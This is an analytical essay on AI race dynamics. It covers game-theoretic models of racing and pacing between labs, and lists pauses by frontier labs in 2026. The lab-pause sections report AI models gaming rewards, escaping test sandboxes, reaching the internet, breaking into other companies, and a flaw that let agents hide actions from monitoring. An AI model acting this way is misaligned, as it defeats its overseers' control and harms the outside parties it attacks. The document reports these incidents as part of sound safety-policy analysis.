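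Now suppose a firm's rival will race whatever the firm does. If the firm slows to half speed, its own progress adds 10 points less to its profit each year, and the rival does nothing in return. If the firm is in the lead, slowing does keep it out of danger until the rival passes the threshold, but that is worth the lost profit only if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.

At a hazard below 5 percent, the firms can't sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing. Above 10 percent, pacing is stable and racing isn't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival were determined to race. Between 5 and 10 percent, both are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do, even though both would earn more by pacing.

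In that middle range, a firm can't end the race by slowing down first. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a profit-maximizing firm refuse to slow down first.

Moving from a race to pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind it runs at full speed, and the two advance together once they are level. A lab that believes it must stay in front to influence safety, as Amodei has argued, would find this hard to accept.

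Pacing also becomes harder once capabilities are far ahead of safety. During a pause, both firms still face the hazard from their existing systems, but their profits stop growing. In the invented example, with a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 12 percent a year, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about three years. Firms that might have paced from the start can therefore wait until a pause is no longer worthwhile to them.

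### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress lowers the danger at a given speed and also makes firms more willing to slow down. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, firms give up less growth by pacing, and the two boundaries fall from 5 and 10 percent a year to 2 and 4 percent. A hazard of 6 percent could previously support either racing or pacing, but now supports only pacing.

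Patience makes a firm more willing to pace only if the hazard grows as capabilities move further beyond the threshold. In that case, the worst danger of a race lies years ahead, and a firm with a high discount rate gives it little weight. If the hazard is constant, as in the invented example, patience doesn't move the boundaries, because the extra growth and the extra danger begin at the same time.

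Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Labs use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see an advance for months. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm can then promise to pace, race in secret, and build up a lead before its rival finds out. The rival will race in response, but the firm that cheated can keep its lead.

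The more strongly the firms prefer pacing, the longer the delay they can tolerate before a rival's new capabilities are discovered. With the original example's hazard of 6 percent a year and a discount rate of 12 percent, pacing can last if new capabilities stay hidden for no more than about three years. With a hazard of 5.1 percent, barely above the lower boundary, a delay of four months is enough to end it. Above the upper boundary, pacing survives any delay. Outside evaluators who reported on a lab's unreleased models would shorten the delay.

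This seems to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, where knowing more about rivals made teams less safe. In that model, teams chose once and couldn't respond to what the others did, so they could use information only to judge how close the race was. When firms can respond, they can also use it to punish a rival that cheats, and the threat of punishment discourages cheating. Near the end of a race, though, information may again make developers less safe. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both developers are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint once a lagging developer sees that its rival is about to deploy and take everything.

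Fudenberg and Koh's model counts only the firms' profits. If the people in charge also cared about the deaths a disaster would cause, pacing would be easier to sustain than the model implies. However, the model also has safety advancing at the same rate whatever the firms do, an assumption that favors pacing.

### A dilemma or a lack of trust?

A philosophy teacher writes in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that many students who grasp the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone ask why anyone is still building it. A common answer is that somebody else would build it otherwise. That answer can describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it knew the other would go slowly. It can also describe an assurance game, in which each side would go slowly if it could be confident the other would too, and races only because it lacks that confidence.

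Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the view that countries, particularly the United States, should race. They first set out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, which form a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then argue that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race.

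Making mutual racing worse doesn't by itself remove the dilemma. If its rival races, a side still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it still gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. The change only increases what both would gain from an agreement. The payoffs form an assurance game only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, for example 2.5 instead of 4.

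Supporters of racing assume that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead may not be enough. AI could improve gradually, with no single advance that gives its owner control over rivals just behind. A large lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can steal the files that contain a trained model, and current security at the labs can't stop a determined state. A country about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

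A lone racer would also face the dangers it created. Making an AI follow its owners' intentions doesn't prevent someone from misusing it, or stop a frightened rival from starting a war. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails them. If these arguments are right, winning alone is worth less than it seems. They apply less well to companies, because a lab can profit from a few months' lead without dominating anyone.

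Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to treating the rival's choice as fixed. They accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, though they are unsure even of that. But one side's racing makes the other's more likely, and cooperation or deterrence can make it less likely. In the original payoffs, a country that expected its rival to copy its choice would get 3 for holding back and 2 for racing, so it would hold back. This requires the rival to see what the country does and respond in time, much as pacing does when capabilities are hidden.

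The amount of danger the second racer adds can determine whether two labs face a dilemma or a lack of trust. In the worked example, a lone racer wins 55 percent of the time. If the risk were instead 15 percent whether one lab raced or both did, two racing labs would get 42.5 each. A lab would then do better by going slowly if its rival was slow (47.5 against 46.75) and by racing if its rival raced (42.5 against 38.25). This is an assurance game, and both labs prefer that both go slowly.

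Trust may have to be strong, however. With these payoffs, a lab should go slowly only if it is at least 85 percent confident that its rival will too, because it loses much more by going slowly against a racing rival than by racing against a slow one. But if each lab also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, 28 percent confidence is enough. As in Tan's model, this loss doesn't affect the lab's choice if the rival races, since the risk is then 15 percent whatever the lab does. But if the rival goes slowly, racing raises the risk from 5 to 15 percent. So the larger the loss a lab assigns to a catastrophe, the less confident it needs to be in its rival before going slowly.

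The two situations call for different remedies. Labs that lack only trust need a convincing reason to expect restraint from each other, and would then keep a promise to slow down voluntarily. Labs in a one-off prisoner's dilemma need penalties or a common rule, because each would break that promise even if it fully believed the other's. A race that lasts for years can turn the second situation into the first. A lab may be tempted to speed up this month, but may prefer to stay slow if it knows its rival would notice and race from then on.

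Labs may race at full speed whether or not they would prefer a slower race, so we can't infer their preference from their pace. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know how much of a lab's gain from speed comes from beating its rivals, which Gan has tried to calculate.

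## How much of the speed comes from competition and how much from impatience?

Gan divides a lab's reasons for speed into impatience, the contest with other labs, and the hazard externality. Only impatience would remain if one owner controlled every lab, since the other two exist only because the labs are separate. He models three equal labs during what he calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists.

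### Three labs and a prize

At full speed, each lab uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 percent to make them safer and 45 percent to serve customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research. A lab that halves its research share finishes only four months later, partly for this reason and partly because it keeps adding chips.

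Safety knowledge builds up over time. A month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8 percent of the hazard still ahead, and a year removes 64 percent. The three labs share the hazard, so a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. About three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

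If all goes well, each lab ends up with a business worth, say, 100, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 300. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three labs finish at the same time.

If all three labs are at full speed, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by almost 0.11 through extra safety knowledge and adds back about 0.026 through longer exposure to existing models. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month in his units. This value falls as the labs slow down, because less hazard remains to remove, and they stop slowing down when it reaches their hurdle.

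### From 0.25 to 8.3 percent

Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year, as in the earlier example of three equal labs, so the hurdle is again 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 0.75 percent for a lab that decides alone. The prize doesn't affect the 0.25 percent figure, because labs bound by a common rule arrive together and a delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning it. The 0.75 percent figure holds only if a lottery decides who gets the prize.

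When the prize depends on arriving early, a month's delay also lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 300, that is an expected loss of 5. A lab that survives can expect 200 (the business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize), so it loses 2.5 percent of its value. Adding the 0.25 percent from discounting brings the private loss from a month's delay to 2.75 percent. A single lab will wait only if the month is worth three times that, so the racing hurdle is 8.25 percent, or 8.3 rounded.

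The 8.3 percent figure (8.25 before rounding) assumes that all three labs wait. A lab that waits alone lowers the cumulative hazard by only 2.75 percent, exactly as much as it loses by waiting. Of the 8.25 percent, impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

### Removing one cause at a time

The table shows the speed and risk for each hurdle. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other outcomes are his own.

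| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if each lab first counts all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still in place. Removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, which is 65 percent.

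The two causes multiply each other, so the share of the race attributed to the contest depends on which cause is counted first. With the contest, a lab loses 11 times as much from a month's delay as it would from discounting alone. The hazard externality triples whatever hurdle the lab has, so the two together raise it 33-fold.

Labs would gain much more under the common rule than by racing. With a business worth 100 and a prize of 300, Gan's payoff formula gives each racing lab an expected value of about 48 at the start of the takeoff period, because the lab has only a one-in-four chance of surviving to collect anything. Under the common rule, the expected value is about 158, even after the lab waits more than four extra years.

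However, those extra years may be unrealistic. The common rule leaves capability research with 0.06 percent of computing power, which nearly stops it. The labs finish in 69 months only because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months, reaching almost 3,000 times its starting level. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth while the labs hardly trained any stronger models.

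Foreign competitors may not allow such a long delay either. If the common rule can add at most 12 months, the best possible outcome is a takeoff period of 30 months with a 47 percent risk.

### A contest fitted to an assumed speed

Gan inferred how strongly a head start affects who wins, rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong that effect must be to make them do so. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are the part that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If the labs hurry for another reason, such as a belief that the danger is small, this method attributes that extra speed to the contest too.

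The risk figures are also judgements. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes rules for slowing American AI development. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives some numbers "for the sake of example": three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, falling to about 40 percent if outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to set how productive safety research is assumed to be.

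The results depend on how productive safety research is. If it were three quarters as productive as assumed, racing labs would put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk would reach 89 percent. If safety research produced no knowledge at all, even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs, because waiting would only prolong their exposure to the risk.

This is a recent working paper by a single author, Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. He says he checked all the output himself. Readers can easily confirm the hurdles and arrival dates by hand from his formulas, but the catastrophe probabilities depend on his simulation code.

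### When the risk is 25 percent

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The value of a month at that speed falls to only 1.7 percent, so a much lower hurdle is enough to keep the labs racing. The contest contributes about 1 point of that hurdle. A common rule would lower the risk from 25 to about 4 percent. Removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 69 percent of that gap, but the contest's average share across both orders of removal is 44 percent, so the externality now explains more than the contest does.

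The labs also gain much less from an agreement when the risk is lower. In the example with a business worth 100 and a prize of 300, the common rule raises a lab's expected value from about 143 to 171 at the lower risk, compared with 48 to 158 at the higher risk.

In this case, a lead has strangely little effect in the fitted contest. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 36 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. Companies that worry about losing a few months' lead presumably think a year matters more than this. If a year's lead mattered as much as in the 75 percent case, labs facing a 25 percent risk would put far more than half their computing power into capability research.

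At a 15 percent risk, removing the contest first closes only 35 percent of the gap. Below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the risk at 5 or 10 percent. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than such estimates because it assumes a full-speed takeoff happens. But a lab acts on its own estimate, and one that thinks the risk is low might move just as fast even if it had nothing to win from its rivals.

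### How impatient would the labs have to be?

Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year is low for a company, and he doesn't vary it. At 12 percent a year, or 1 percent a month, his formula for the racing hurdle gives a total of 8.25 points, of which discounting supplies 1, the hazard externality 2 and the contest 5.25. The contest still supplies most of the hurdle, but impatience supplies much more of it than at 3 percent.

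Impatience alone could have the same effect as the contest if a lab's discount rate were high enough. Without a contest, a lab's hurdle is three times its discount rate, so a hurdle of 8.25 percent a month would require a discount rate of 2.75 percent a month, or about 33 percent a year. The average adult showed roughly that rate in the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, but it is well above the return investors normally expect from a large company.

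With a 25 percent catastrophe risk, the same calculation gives a rate of only about 7 percent a year, and many investors expect at least that much. So ordinary commercial impatience could produce the assumed speed at this lower risk, provided each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others.

Even these impatient labs would prefer to slow down together. With a discount rate of 7 percent a year and no competition, the best shared rule would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to about 37 months and lower the risk from 25 to about 8 percent.

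### One careful lab

In the 75 percent case, if only one lab adopts the research share of the common rule, its rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Most of this reduction comes from the careful lab itself. If its rivals had carried on as before, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger had almost disappeared. A lab that makes a milder cut, to 10 percent of research, lowers the risk to 68 percent. That is 30 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone, about the same share as for the stricter cut.

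The careful lab arrives about four years after its two rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. Its restraint makes everybody safer, but its own expected value falls from 48 to about 38, while each rival's rises from 48 to about 101.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than three times the value of each lab's business, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's example, the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and slow down only if it is large. The labs also choose their research shares just once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can't make their own restraint conditional on the others'.

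### More labs, shared findings and better safety

Adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab ignores a larger share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Going from two labs to four cuts the time taken from almost 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53 percent to 81 percent.

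This comparison holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, so each lab is less hazardous when there are four than when there are three. If each lab instead adds the same hazard regardless of how many others there are, labs may slow down as more join. Even then, the total risk rises with each extra lab in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

Gan also finds that labs would stop racing if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. The hazard externality would disappear too. A lab that did more research would advance the shared frontier, so it would bear a third of the extra hazard but also contribute only a third of the extra speed. Its hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule.

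Publication would probably work less well in practice. If labs published after six months, each discovery would give its owner a six-month head start, and some of the competition would return. Labs could also keep their best research private. The findings would reach foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse them. Gan leaves out both groups, the second because he treats the danger as AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

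Better safety research lowers the risk, but labs respond by moving faster, which offsets part of the improvement. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace. But because there is less hazard ahead, waiting another month achieves less, so the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent. The risk ends up at 66 percent, which means the faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

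Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety has a similar effect. The labs put the rest into capability research and serve no customers, and the risk is 54 percent. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to slow development little.

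In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes firms more willing to pace development, because it raises the level below which it is perfectly safe. Gan's model has no such level. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether safety research can make a given generation of AI models safe or only less dangerous.

### What the sensitivity checks leave standing

Racing labs go faster than they would jointly choose in all the cases Gan reports, which include takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months, different mixes of hazard and a smaller prize. Takeoffs shorter than about 13 months cause a technical problem, because no contest strength makes labs settle on the assumed 50 percent. If Gan keeps the original contest strength for these takeoffs, labs race as fast as they can.

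The contest's share is much less certain. When he varies one assumption at a time, the share of the gap closed by removing the contest first ranges from 69 percent, at the 25 percent risk, to 96 percent. He doesn't test the higher discount rates, which would lower the share further.

All of these results count only the owners' loss of the company in a catastrophe, not the loss of their own lives or anyone else's. Suppose the people in charge valued staying alive as much as everything they expected from the company. They would then lose twice as much in a catastrophe but no more from a month's delay, so the racing hurdle would halve to about 4.1 percent. At a hurdle of 4.5 percent, Gan finds a risk of 49 percent instead of 75. But if he added this fear of death and again set the strength of the contest to match the assumed speed, the labs would race as before, and the contest would have to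 be stronger.

### Who gives up the computing power?

More safety research leaves less computing power for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same takeoff model to examine whether a single regulated lab should take the extra computing power from serving customers or from capability research. Customers would either get less service now or wait longer for better models. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show who would bear the financial cost.

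Taking computing power from capability research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower development also gives safety knowledge time to build up. But it delays the end of the takeoff period, after which the lab no longer needs those chips for research and could use them to serve customers. If all the chips could switch to serving customers at once, the delay would be expensive, and taking computing power from customers would be the cheaper way to reduce risk. If none could switch, for example because they were designed for training, slowing capability research would be cheaper.

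In the main example, customers may lose services worth about two months of the takeoff period. The lab can then raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to almost 15 percent without delaying anything, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent, because early knowledge gives protection for longer. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point in either case.

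Each further cut to the computing power that serves customers hurts them more than the last. Once they have lost about 30 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, taking computing power from capability research is a smaller loss, even if every chip could later serve customers.

A lab also gives up less by taking computing power for extra safety work from capability research if that research already uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's total, because a small cut then barely slows it. Anthropic may be in this position. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Gan concludes from the other 73 percent that Anthropic should slow capability research to free computing power for extra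 safety work.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The 73 percent includes free use of Claude. Without it, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. That is barely above the threshold, and it still includes some safety research. The threshold also depends heavily on how much customers are assumed to value extra service.

The same accounts suggest how much Anthropic values capability research. The company earned $16.3 billion in that half-year while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers, and it says customers want more computing power than it can supply. It could probably have earned more right away by moving chips from research to serving customers. Gan infers that Anthropic values research more than the sales it gives up, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals. But a company without rivals might also give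 up sales today to have a better product next year, so the choice doesn't show how much of that value comes from competition.

This second model includes rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay. In a real race, a lab would fall behind if it took computing power from capability research, but would lose sales and keep its place if it took the computing power from its customers. A lab deciding for itself therefore has a reason to take it from customers even where slowing down would harm them less.

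## What have frontier labs given up for safety on their own?

In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops capability research on its own finishes four years late and loses about a fifth of its expected value. No real lab has gone that far, but during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training or withheld models without waiting for rivals to do the same. The table lists the main cases.

| When (2026) | What the lab held back | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
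|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of the training of Mythos Preview | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training |
| February to June | Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | The model's hacking ability | About four months |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were outpacing its checks | About a month |
| Spring | Anthropic paused most new product features | Security was falling behind | Until most teams met security targets, by early summer |
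| Summer | OpenAI paused some frontier training | Its agents broke into another company | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Its models broke into real systems during tests | Several weeks, longer for some |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A model got past its internet restrictions | 11 days |
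| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers | It dropped the planned October release |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

### OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the pause to isolate its training systems and monitor them more closely. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls, but OpenAI held back the largest run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

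The pause covered only part of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued, so the company could keep selling its existing models.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying parts of the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's own rules class as critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did reach that level but that the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI began the release two days later and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

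It is hard to tell how much this delay improved safety. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But these are different models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the pause, and OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published an estimate of how much any of its pauses lowered the probability of catastrophe, so nobody can check whether the reduction was large enough to justify the delay.

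On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

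Those 11 days are the best evidence that a short pause can reduce danger, because OpenAI found specific ways its models could have escaped. There may have been others. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

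OpenAI probably gave up more revenue by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers voiced safety concerns. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks during internal tests. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra money they would have spent on a better model.

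OpenAI had withheld a model before. In July 2025, it postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for the second time in four weeks. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, the company wanted to run more safety tests because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI released the model the following month.

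### Anthropic

Anthropic's first pauses of 2026 came before the summer's break-ins. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring, the company was producing training environments (the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning and their supporting software) faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use as faulty and returned them to use only after fixing them.

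The freeze shows both caution and haste, because Anthropic had been training models in those faulty environments until then. It later trained a model on such environments on purpose, and in simulations the model broke out of its restrictions and attacked other systems. The company suspects the faults it missed contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and stopped developing most new features. This had a direct commercial cost, though some of the work would have paid for itself, since customers want a reliable product that keeps their data private.

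Around the same time, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reports. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, this may be the most a frontier lab has given up for safety on its own, but this is his own estimate, made months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, but adds that sometimes it doesn't.

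A lab that withholds a model loses sales but can still use the model internally to build the next one, so its research need not slow down. If it pauses training instead, it can keep selling its existing models but risks losing its lead. The two measures also protect against different dangers, since withholding a model stops customers from misusing it but doesn't stop it from escaping during training or testing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

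In August, after its models had broken into real systems during outside tests, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review.

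Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

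Six weeks is a large part of a three- or four-month lead, but a small part of a year's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. In fact, smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

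The delay also served Anthropic's own interests. In the prospectus for its sale of shares, the company said it had postponed the training to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A company with no concern for anyone else's safety would still accept some delay to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset.

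Outsiders can't check how long the delay is. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But it also notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a good reason to believe that the company did postpone something.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The warning gives little indication of how large a loss the company expected, because prospectuses list almost anything that could go wrong, and this one had about 94 pages of risks.

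Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During that time, researchers can study the model and still use it for safety work. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

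### Google, Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google and xAI do not seem to have announced any comparable delay. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

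A lab can also pause training without telling anyone. Anthropic didn't disclose its April freeze until the end of August, so Google and xAI may also have slowed down at times without disclosing it. But a lab that asks others to slow down has a strong reason to publicise its own pauses, and the two labs with the longest records of pausing have also been the most vocal about pacing.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

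Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a change that the AI policy publication Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

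Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will carry on without it. It had also hoped that other companies would copy its promise and that governments would legislate. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that neither happened. OpenAI and Google published similar safety frameworks but didn't promise to stop training, and the US federal government passed no such law. Anthropic replaced the promise with a published list of safety goals, which it says are not commitments.

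These reasons are coherent, but Anthropic already had rivals that hadn't promised to stop when it made its pledge in 2023. By 2026 the models were much more capable, so a pause was more likely to be necessary and would have meant giving up more. A promise to stop is most useful in that situation, because few people need a promise to do something that requires no sacrifice.

Even so, Anthropic voluntarily paused some of its training six months later and postponed pretraining in the autumn, though no pledge required either and its rivals kept training. It had given up the obligation to pause, which was tied to a condition that outsiders could cite. The company now chooses when a pause starts and what would be enough to end it.

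Some people inside the labs think that isn't enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. According to Business Today's summary, some employees want the companies to stop training new models, and some fear executives will put commercial interests first. OpenAI replied that it had introduced safety requirements that could slow future releases. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, but they have seen models that the public hasn't.

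Both companies also kept selling new products throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

### Staff and computing power

Neither company seems to publish the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no figure.

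Anthropic has given some numbers for the staff it moved. Besides the 150 product engineers in the spring, it transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that make models more capable, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Moving a researcher from capabilities to safety slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work. But it is impossible to say how much the balance changed without knowing how many people worked in each area before.

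In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported at the time that the team had never received the promised amount.

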